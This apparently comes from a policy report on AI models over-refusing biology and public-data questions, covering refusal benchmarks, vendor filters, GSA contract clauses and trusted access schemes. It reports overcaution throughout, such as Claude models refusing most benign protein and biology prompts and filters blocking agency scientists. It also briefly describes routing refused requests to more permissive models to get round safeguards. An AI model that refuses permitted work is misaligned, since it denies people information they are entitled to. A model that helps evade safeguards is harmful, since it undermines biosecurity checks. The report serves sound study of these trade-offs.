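Kimi looks like the most cautious model, but it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts and 95.3% of the dual-use ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused only 46.3% of all prompts, but that was 3.0% of the benign ones and 81.7% of the dual-use ones. The researchers summarise this difference with a standard measure called *Youden's J*:

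J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses every dangerous request and answers every ordinary one scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. Grok had the best score in the test, 0.787, and Kimi scored 0.038.

A stricter model can score worse than its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt, so its successor, Opus 4.7, could not improve on that measure. But Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, up from 33.3%, and J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

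J has its own weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct even though those prompts describe legitimate research. One is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment, so a model that helps may be making a reasonable choice. The team also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused these 96% of the time, compared with only 17% for the dual-use prompts. If the harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones in the formula, Gemini's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, the second-highest score. Three models, including Llama, each refused only one of their 75 attempts at the harmful prompts, which is hard to defend under any policy.

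Counting refusals also hides partial help. Gemini gave a partial answer, with caveats or omissions, to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts. Such an answer might leave out the dangerous step or include only that step. Mahato (2026, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*) tested whether other models could reliably judge what information remained in these answers, and none met the standards set in advance.

For a science agency, the results by type of task may be more useful than the overall rates, because an agency assistant spends much more time finding and analysing data than designing proteins. The researchers found that the four Claude models together refused 83.6% of requests to redesign enzymes using harmless human proteins, but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure. On data-analysis coding tasks, the Claude models refused 35% of the borderline prompts, compared with 100% for every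 other type of task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern and refused 97% of all the coding prompts. An agency that looked only at the overall rates could therefore easily choose the wrong model.

### Alarming words and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to requests whose wording can be misleading about their danger. It includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, many of which sound dangerous because they contain words like "pathogen" or "toxin". It also includes 46 invented threat tasks that sound ordinary but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file that the model has to examine to notice the problem.

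The models worked as agents that could open files and use software tools. The team tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, running each three times on every task. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with hidden threats. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than those with hidden threats.

The combinations that refused the most threats also tended to refuse the most routine tasks (correlation 0.91). The researchers infer that the same surface wording triggered both kinds of refusal. Most refusals came from the developers' filters, which can block a request before the model reads the data. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

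To test whether models do better when they think about the risk first, the team asked them to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the threats, up from 13%. The researchers find this promising, although the filters blocked so many requests that few judgements remained to study. But considering the risk first also seems to have made GPT-5.5 refuse more ordinary work. In one set-up, it refused 20% of routine tasks itself, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked.

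The researchers chose routine tasks with alarming words and threat tasks without them. Their results therefore show that filters have a serious weakness, but not how often it causes errors in everyday use. The researchers also accept that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks.

A public agency would face problems similar to both halves of the test. A filter that reacts mainly to wording might refuse the homeowner's question about arsenic, yet help someone compile the documents on the water treatment works, because those requests may contain no alarming words.

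### A narrow band of hazardous information

The third benchmark, *BioTIER*, tests whether models can withhold a small amount of hazardous information while still answering questions about the rest of the subject. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 cover a narrow set of the highest-risk topics, 149 cover a wider range of dual-use research, and 144 are benign. Some of the benign prompts are safe questions about sensitive subjects, including the history and general principles of fields that could be misused.

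The researchers gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. They assumed the user was a member of the general public, so they counted a refusal as correct for the 398 prompts in the first two groups. Refusal rates for these prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Their unnecessary refusals were concentrated among safe questions on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's models were also more likely than recent OpenAI and Google models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. This could inconvenience a health agency, because the public is more likely to ask how a disease spreads than how to grow the germ in a laboratory.

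Several models appear in both this test and Weidener's, with very different results.

| Model | Benign prompts refused, RefusalBench | Dual-use prompts refused, RefusalBench | Benign prompts refused, *BioTIER* | Hazardous prompts refused, *BioTIER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 21.3% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 23.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | About 2% or less | 67.2% |
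| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2% to 5% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | About 2% or less | Under 30% |

Kimi refused almost everything in one test and little in the other. Part of the gap comes from the benign questions, since the first test asks for detailed protein designs and the second contains many short, general questions. The teams may also have accessed the model through services with different filters. An agency therefore cannot assume that a published over-refusal rate will hold for its own users. For a chatbot that serves the general public, the lower figures are probably more accurate, because few users will ask for protein designs.

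*BioTIER* recorded whether a model gave the information the user asked for, but not whether the answer was accurate or would help anyone cause harm. It used single questions and did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English. A high score therefore shows that a model usually refuses direct requests, but a persistent user may still get an answer.

Such a user could also try another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts.

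### What an agency can change

An agency that buys a model usually inherits its vendor's filter. Mahato works out what this means for over-refusal. Let *p* be the share of legitimate questions that the vendor's system refuses, and let *d* be the share of the remaining legitimate questions that the agency's own filter refuses. The total share refused is

p + (1 − p) × d.

The total can never be lower than *p*, however well the agency designs its own filter. On one set of legitimate biology questions, *p* was 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but zero for Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. If an agency used Opus 4.8 and added a filter that wrongly refused 5% of the questions that got through, the share refused would rise from 33.1% to 36.4%.

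Adding a filter may not make the assistant better at telling dangerous questions from ordinary ones. In one of Mahato's tests, the vendor's safeguards on a Claude Opus model refused dual-use prompts 55.3 percentage points more often than matching benign ones. One added filter left that gap unchanged, and another narrowed it by 4.3 points. These filters were experimental, and a better one might do more, but an agency should measure the gain before accepting the extra refusals.

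Rewording the system prompt helps with some models. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative wordings on five models, using 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, which suggests that most of their refusals came from a filter the system prompt doesn't control. The rates of the other three models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. An agency using one of those three could greatly change what its assistant refuses by rewriting a few sentences, perhaps without intending to.

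The vendor can also change the filter after the agency has tested it. *BioTIER* repeated its test on four models on 2 July 2026, a few weeks after the first run. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same, but the other three had shifted substantially. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%.

Google apparently got Gemini to miss fewer dangerous requests without a noticeable rise in over-refusal. Gemini still answered nearly as many benign prompts as before, and almost all its refusals now came from a separate filter instead of the model. A developer therefore does not always have to trade one error for the other.

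### Fable 5 and the hantavirus outbreak

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Claude models from 2025 were clearly too weak to help a skilled person with dangerous research, but the company can no longer be certain of this for its newer models. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, "out of an abundance of caution". All three benchmarks predate Fable 5.2, released in November, so they cannot show whether Anthropic has since made those safeguards more precise.

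In May 2026, there was an outbreak of hantavirus, a rodent-borne infection that can be fatal, among passengers on a cruise ship, the MV *Hondius* (Stobbe, 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*). That month, in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum user called pell described asking Claude how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. A filter on Opus 4.7 paused the chat. The notice said that the filter sometimes stopped "normal, safe chats" and offered to continue with Sonnet 4, an older model.

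This is one person's account, but it fits the benchmark results. The user at least learned from the notice that a filter had intervened and that there was another way to get an answer.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* makes a more serious claim, that Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article credits the Wall Street Journal for some of its other findings but gives no source for this one. It does not report what the researchers asked, how many of them Claude refused or whether the refusals delayed their work.

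The timing is also puzzling, because the CDC's parent department, HHS, had already cut off staff access to Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that President Trump issued an order on 27 February in a dispute with Anthropic. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes a subsequent department email telling employees that they could no longer use Claude "through the HHS enterprise environment". That wording doesn't rule out access by another route, such as a research partner's account, but nobody has publicly confirmed one. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*.

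The CDC report is plausible, but it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, it shows an especially harmful case of over-refusal, because the people refused were government scientists responding to an emergency.

### The developers' defence

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic argues it cannot reliably tell good research from bad, and that missing a real threat could be much worse than refusing a scientist. This argument uses the same logic as the comparison of expected harms.

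The company supported its argument in September 2026 with five cases from its own platform:

- **A virus grant application.** A classifier blocked a request for help with research on how a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades immunity. The request came through a service that gave scientists covert access from countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude.
- **Bird flu experiments.** A researcher planned work on how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such content on stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.
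- **A poxvirus grant application.** Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project focused on weakening the virus.
- **A collection of venom molecules.** A researcher built software to design new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
- **Redesigned toxins.** A researcher working for a national programme asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

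Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases. Its classifiers stopped the most worrying requests in the first two cases but let most of the work in the other three proceed, so the word "blocked" in the headlines overstates their role. The company says it designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, and that in highly technical areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm." It concludes that only vetted users should get the most advanced biological help.

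Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists meant harm. It chose which cases to publish and withheld the names and many of the details, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. The five cases are a reason for Fable to have safeguards, but they are not evidence of how well those safeguards work, because none of the cases involved Fable.

The first case also shows that a refusal can move a request elsewhere. The people running the covert service programmed it to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned their accounts, they regained access within days. The bird flu case is more favourable to Anthropic because the models that still gave the researcher some help could contribute less.

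Anthropic's own monitoring supports the point that dangerous requests are rare. The company examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states, a group it had reason to watch closely, and found about 35 research efforts, most of which seemed to be ordinary civilian science.

OpenAI has leaned further towards answering. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that executives told staff the models should not say "no" too often, in case they blocked health researchers. From the summer of 2025 onwards, hundreds of users asked about poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school student could follow. Those users are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's total, but the missed dangers were real, and OpenAI could count only the ones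 it noticed.

The developers' defence is strongest for detailed help with laboratory work. It gives an agency much less reason to refuse a nurse who asks about published case numbers, because the answer adds little that could help an attacker. Anthropic identified its five cases partly from account records and long message histories. A public agency whose chatbot does not identify its users would have far less information and would have to judge most questions by their wording.

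### Testing an agency's own assistant

None of the three benchmarks tested an agency assistant or included questions about an agency's own datasets. Weidener and colleagues came closest, because they took their proteins from two open research databases, UniProt and Open Targets. Models that refused their prompts were refusing to work with published data, but the prompts involved designing something new rather than looking up or explaining an entry. The CitizenQuery test used government information, but its questions covered everyday services. The benchmarks also leave out chemical plants, water systems and poisons in the environment, so nobody has good figures on how models handle the homeowner's question about arsenic.

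An agency could fill much of this gap cheaply. The geological survey, for instance, could write several hundred ordinary questions from its own tables, add real questions from users, and test the finished assistant on them with its search index, system prompt and filters in place. Staff would then check by hand each refusal and each reply stating that the data did not exist.

A test with few questions can miss a common fault. If an assistant refuses none of *n* representative questions, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong refusals is below about 3/*n*. For 300 questions, that limit is about 1%, and a 1% rate would still mean about 1,000 wrong refusals a year in the health agency example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions with no refusals.

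Testing whether an assistant answers dangerous requests is harder for an agency, because somebody has to write realistic requests and keep them secure. Weidener's team withheld its 15 harmful prompts from the public, and Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to most of their tasks. An agency could ask such a group to test its assistant. It should also arrange to repeat both tests whenever the vendor changes the model or its filters, which requires the vendor to tell the agency about those changes.

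## How government contracts allocate control over refusals

An agency's contract with its vendor determines whether the vendor must tell it about a new filter and what say, if any, the agency has over what its assistant refuses. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts that other US federal agencies buy from, so its terms affect many of them. In 2026 it wrote three versions of a clause on AI. The first would have barred an assistant from refusing requests because of its vendor's own policies, and the last is much milder.

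### How a vendor's policy reaches an agency's screen

AI developers publish *usage policies*, which list what customers may not do with their models. An agency usually accepts the policy along with the vendor's other standard terms. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, includes terms of service among these standard agreements and notes that the agreements may appear on a screen during software installation.

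The developer enforces its policy through training and filters. A homeowner who asks the geological survey's chatbot about arsenic never sees the policy, but a filter the developer built to stop poisoners may still block the reply.

There is often another company between the agency and the developer. The agency may hire a contractor to build a chatbot on the developer's model, and the contractor may have no more influence over the developer than any other customer. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* considers a contractor that has only a "non-negotiable click-through" agreement with the developer. If the survey complained about the arsenic refusal, that contractor could pass the complaint on but not change the filter.

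The government can override a vendor's terms with an *order-of-precedence* provision, which determines which document prevails when two conflict. All three versions of GSA's clause had one. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the first version would have prevailed even over vendor terms that the government had already accepted. But the provision helps an agency only if the clause contains a rule that the vendor's policy contradicts. It also doesn't change the software, so the vendor still has to turn off the filter.

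### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The company argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law has not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of somebody's life, known as the mosaic effect.

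The department replied that it had no plans to do either. It objected on principle to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Neither side gave way, and in February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued the following month.

The order extended a dispute about weapons and surveillance to agencies that had no part in it. The health department, for example, banned Claude as a result. A scientist there who had relied on the model lost more than any filter would have withheld, because the ban also removed answers to ordinary questions. Switching models would also have changed which questions staff saw refused.

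Both sides had a reasonable point about who should be in control. Officials, unlike vendors, answer to Congress and the courts for how they use a tool. But a vendor may know better than its customer where the tool fails, and "lawful" is a weak limit when legislators have not yet considered what the tool makes possible. Both points also apply to a health agency's chatbot, although the danger there would more often come from a member of the public than from the agency.

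### The March draft bans refusals

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause in March. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the key provision as "clearly written in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic". The draft doesn't mention the dispute, but it would have given every agency that bought AI through GSA much the same right the Pentagon had demanded.

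GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose." It said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the vendor's "discretionary policies," but that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the ban would have covered filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is running, to the extent that they go further than the law requires. Because of the exception, a vendor would have had to switch off a discretionary filter on request but could have left a trained refusal in place. Filters caused most of the refusals in the agent test described earlier, so the ban could have removed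 the main obstacle there, though the models might then have declined some of the tasks that the filters had blocked. A vendor that wanted to keep a restriction could also have avoided the ban by training the restriction into its next model.

The March draft would have helped the geological survey. Answering questions about well water is plainly a lawful government purpose, and no law requires a chatbot to avoid the word "arsenic". The survey could have told its contractor to have the filter removed, and the contractor would have been responsible for the developer's compliance, regardless of any click-through agreement.

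A health agency could have made the same demand about questions on dangerous pathogens. The draft did not distinguish these from questions about the arsenic table, and left the agency to decide what its assistant should withhold. It banned only refusals based on the vendor's policies, so an agency could still write its own restrictions into the system prompt or add its own filter. GSA also let the agency and the vendor agree to revise this part of the clause when placing an order. A cautious agency could therefore have kept the vendor's pathogen filter and had its other filters removed, if the vendor was willing to separate them.

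The draft would also have made some hidden losses visible. A system would have had to report when and why it passed a request to a different model, and to list the sources it retrieved, with direct links. These requirements might have helped agencies as much as the ban itself.

### The June draft removes the ban

The first draft met "substantial pushback from industry", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA published a second draft on 17 June. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments by 3 August and left open whether it would then act through a formal regulation or a quicker process.

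The new draft was narrower and dealt with protecting government data that a language model processes. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA had removed the provision that barred a system from refusing on the basis of the vendor's policies. GSA had also narrowed the licence, which had covered any lawful purpose, to the purpose and scope of the particular contract and to features that the vendor already offered commercially.

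Under these terms the survey would have bought the vendor's ordinary product, including its filters. The clause still prevailed over conflicting vendor policies, but with the ban removed, a usage policy on poisons had little to conflict with. The survey could have asked for a version with a lighter filter if the vendor sold one. Otherwise it would have had to negotiate, reword its instructions or choose another model.

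PilieroMazza, another law firm, judged that the clause's obligations had become "far more detailed and enforceable" for contractors still within its scope, so the clause did not become easier for vendors overall.

### The clause in force since October

GSA announced the third version on 28 September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this version is a *class deviation*, a departure from the agency's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts.

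GSA's AI contract clause covers chatbots, agents and similar tools that the government buys, if a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026). An agency assistant bought through GSA would normally be covered. An outside company's chatbot that reads an agency's data through a connector would not, because the government isn't buying it. The clause also doesn't automatically apply when an agency buys an assistant through its own contracting office.

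GSA does not appear to have restored the ban on refusals. Will's detailed account of the changes mentions no such term, though it would have been among the most contentious in the clause. The closest term is weaker and requires the vendor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The vendor must also make the model favour accuracy and admit uncertainty.

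In March, GSA required the system to be truthful "in responding to" factual questions, which assumed that it would respond. Read literally, the new sentence also requires the vendor to try to make the system respond. That may be an accident of editing, and GSA has not said that it meant to address refusals. But if the survey's assistant kept refusing to list the counties with the most arsenic, the survey could fairly argue that its vendor had not made reasonable efforts. The argument would be much weaker if the assistant withheld information about pathogens, because the vendor could call its filter a reasonable precaution.

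| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Banned, without requiring retraining | No ban | No reported ban; "reasonable efforts" to respond to factual questions |
| Suspending use of the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| If the survey's assistant refuses the arsenic question | The survey can demand that the vendor remove the filter | The survey has to negotiate or switch models | The survey can complain of insufficient effort, run its own tests or suspend use |

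The clause also gives a vendor seven calendar days to report a material change to a model that reduces safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the outputs less truthful or worse in performance. The vendor would therefore have to tell an agency about a filter that had become more lenient, but might not have to report one that had become stricter. If a stricter filter began to catch questions about arsenic, the vendor could say that its guardrails had increased. The survey would have a good argument that refusing more questions counts as worse performance, but it would first have to discover the change.

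In the July retests described earlier, two models had become more lenient and Gemini's filter had become stricter. The vendors of the two more lenient models would probably have had to report the change, while Google could plausibly have said nothing about Gemini's. An agency that cares about over-refusal would do well to ask for notice of both kinds of change when it places an order.

The right to test partly makes up for this gap. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include wrong refusals. The survey could run its several hundred arsenic and groundwater questions every week and detect a stricter filter itself. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of these tests, notice of changes and access to a replacement model.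 The March draft set that access at a minimum of 30 days for a major new version and 15 days for a minor one, but required vendors only to make a reasonable effort to provide it.

If the tests go badly, the government can suspend use of the model at any time. This gives an agency some leverage over its vendor, but it is a poor remedy for over-refusal, because homeowners would get even less information from the survey's chatbot if it were suspended.

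Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, so the terms could change again. GSA had set no dates for the rulemaking when it announced the clause, and Zava still described the process as upcoming in late November.

### What vendors objected to

Contractors' main complaint about the March ban was that they could not tell what it covered. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out that GSA had not defined "discretionary policies", and that safety training is hard to separate from the rest of a model. The second point is technically correct, although GSA had partly addressed it by excluding retraining. The missing definition was a real defect, because a developer that blocks questions about nerve agents might call this a policy, a legal precaution or simply how the product works, and the ban would have applied only if it was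 a policy.

The June draft removed that problem but left others. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. An agency that runs an open model on its own computers can change what the model refuses by altering its filters, or even its training, without asking a vendor. GSA has since relaxed its rules on foreign control for models whose weights, code and data are all public. Models with only public weights do not get the same exception.

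BSA, a software industry association, wanted GSA to exclude retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases from the clause. The exclusion would suit companies that supply only a search index, but it would also prevent the agency from using the contract to govern one of the least visible points of control.

### Civil-liberties groups and the "unbiased AI principles"

Civil-liberties groups worried more about officials dictating answers than about vendors refusing. Their concern goes back to a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March wording required a system to be truthful and to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion."

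The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups named these principles as a key concern in their comments on the June draft. GSA then cut the list of principles from the clause, although vendors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who responded to the cut with "Hallelujah" but added that GSA could do only so much while the order stood.

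The groups' remaining worry is the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supports testing for bias but objected that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, but much less than the earlier drafts had.

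This could affect published data directly. Suppose somebody asks a health agency's chatbot about deaths in childbirth, and it mentions that the agency's own figures differ between racial groups. An official who considered this ideological could threaten to suspend the model, and the vendor might quietly make it omit such comparisons. Nobody has reported such a case under the clause, but a vendor that can lose its contract at any time has a reason to comply.

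### The safety objection and the government's answer

From a safety point of view, the March ban was flawed because it treated every lawful request alike. A developer that has seen people misuse its model across millions of conversations would have had to remove a pathogen filter because one agency asked. The agency could have added its own filter, but few agencies have the staff to build a good one. Ward & Berry, writing on behalf of contractors, also called trained-in safety mechanisms "essential for preventing harmful or biased AI outputs."

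The March draft forbade refusals based on the vendor's discretion, but it also required vendors to report within seven days if they weakened their safeguards. GSA dropped the first rule and kept the second, which suggests that it came to see vendors' guardrails more as something to monitor than to remove.

GSA has said little publicly about its reasons. A spokesperson told Will that the agency was using comments to reduce duplicated burdens, clarify what contractors must do and "improve commercial workability." That explains why GSA generally backed away from terms that vendors disliked, but it does not address the safety or civil-liberties objection. The government's best reply is still the Pentagon's argument that public officials should decide how to use a tool for lawful public work. That argument is strongest for data that officials have already reviewed and published.

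A ban limited to such data would have avoided much of the conflict. GSA could, for instance, have barred vendors from blocking questions about an agency's published datasets, except on topics that the agency and vendor would have had to list in the order. The survey would have received answers about arsenic, and a health agency could have kept a filter on pathogens.

### No right for the person asking

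All of these terms protect the government as a customer. Even under the March draft, a homeowner could not have used the ban to get an answer, because the homeowner was not a party to the contract and only the government could have enforced it. If the survey had accepted or requested its vendor's filter, the chatbot could have kept refusing. The homeowner has a right to the arsenic table under FOIA, but almost certainly no right to have a chatbot explain it.

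The contract might still help someone find out why an assistant refused. The March draft gave the government ownership of prompts, system prompts, responses and logs. An agency that owns and holds these would find it hard to deny that they are its records, so a requester could ask for them under FOIA. The vendor's own documents would probably be harder to obtain, because the same draft required the government to keep them confidential unless a specific law compelled their release. The vendor could also argue that the rules behind its filter were trade secrets.

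The final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. The government wrote this mosaic-effect rule to stop vendors from learning too much about it from its logs. The clause creates no new FOIA exemption, but an agency that did not want to release a log of refused questions might well cite it when looking for an exemption to claim.

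## Who should write the withholding rules

A contract can give an agency some control over its vendor's filter, but somebody still has to decide what the assistant should withhold. That rule could come from the company that built the model, the agency that owns the data, a central government office for security or science, or an independent review board.

### The vendor

AI companies write most of these rules today, and they know things about their models that nobody else does. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. An agency could not have learned this by studying its own datasets.

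A company can also change its rules quickly. Fable 5 launched on 9 June with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the instructions that define what its classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, retrained the classifier and announced the new version on 7 August. In its tests, biology questions triggered a switch to the weaker Opus 5 about 85% less often. Fable 5 now answered most everyday questions about symptoms and test results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

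The first version of the filter also shows that a vendor's rule can suit an agency badly. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology because building a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else. That was a sensible choice for a company with many programmers among its customers, but most of the questions a health agency gets are about biology. If the agency had built its public chatbot on Fable 5, the filter would have diverted almost every question about disease, including questions about figures the agency had just published.

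Some wrong refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it considers very likely harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. A vendor is free to make that choice about its own product. It has no duty to publish anything, and it answers mainly to its customers, who do not include the homeowner using a geological survey's chatbot.

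### Trusted access schemes

The main remedy vendors offer scientists is trusted access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms on which organisations can use its ordinary models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and describe research that fits the organisation's mission. Public health work and supervised teaching qualify. Applicants must also answer questions about controls on insiders, such as background checks, and the organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access "in its sole discretion", and the terms provide no appeal.

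A separate scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of life sciences models. When GPT-Rosalind launched, The Decoder reported that organisations had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure settings. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and analysing data, while Research covers more advanced biology and requires a further review. After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator there switches the model on for named users. Academic laboratories have a separate route, which is open only to those at American universities.

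Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. In August, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists on its new research plan would be limited to its weaker Opus models while it built the programme. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later announced that vetted scientists would get Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for biology. At that point, only a set of American organisations had access.

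Some scientists complain that other people now decide which tools they may use. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan wrote that the filter had refused a basic question about infected cells. The university had no institutional account through which to apply for access, so a personal subscription was the only option. An immunology student in the United States asked why individuals could not apply with transcripts, publications and a background check. Another researcher feared that the scheme would widen the gap between major research centres and laboratories in countries such as Brazil. The posts are anonymous, and people with complaints are more likely to post, so the thread does not show how common the problem is. But OpenAI's terms confirm the main complaint, because they require applicants to act for an organisation.

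Trusted access could work for an agency's staff tool, because a health agency is a real organisation with a research purpose and can name its users. This approach suits a public tool badly, because the agency must publish its data for anyone and so has no defined group of users to vet. OpenAI also forbids approved GPT-Rosalind customers from offering the model to outside users through a product, agent or service, so a public chatbot apparently could not use it. The agency's staff could then get a fuller explanation of a public dataset than the taxpayers who funded it.

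Vetting can still be useful to agencies. No open data law entitles anyone to laboratory advice, so an agency could leave such advice to a service that vets its users and keep its own data chatbot open to everyone.

### The agency that owns the data

Congress already lets agencies decide whether to publish data in the first place. Their staff know what a table contains, who relies on it and what similar information is public. If an agency withholds a file, it has to give a reason that a court may examine. These are strong arguments for letting the agency write the rules for its own assistant. The UK's Government Digital Service has done roughly this for GOV.UK Chat.

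Most agencies know much less about the model and cannot easily tell whether it gives a beginner dangerous help. An agency without staff to test it may accept the vendor's settings. Two agencies that hold the same virus data might adopt different rules, and people would soon learn which agency's chatbot withholds less.

The worst danger is that an agency will use safety as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. The EPA took down its chemical facility tool in an evening, and a rule for a chatbot would be even easier to abuse. People who use a file notice and complain when it disappears, but it may take months for anyone to notice a pattern if a chatbot stops discussing a file that is still online.

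### A central office and the June 2026 export restrictions

A central office, unlike an agency, can bind every American AI company at once. That would stop users refused by one American chatbot from turning to another. A security office may also know about threats that it cannot disclose to a geological survey.

The US government used this power in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Amazon's chief executive told White House officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS NewsHour. That afternoon the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American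 use of export controls of this kind.

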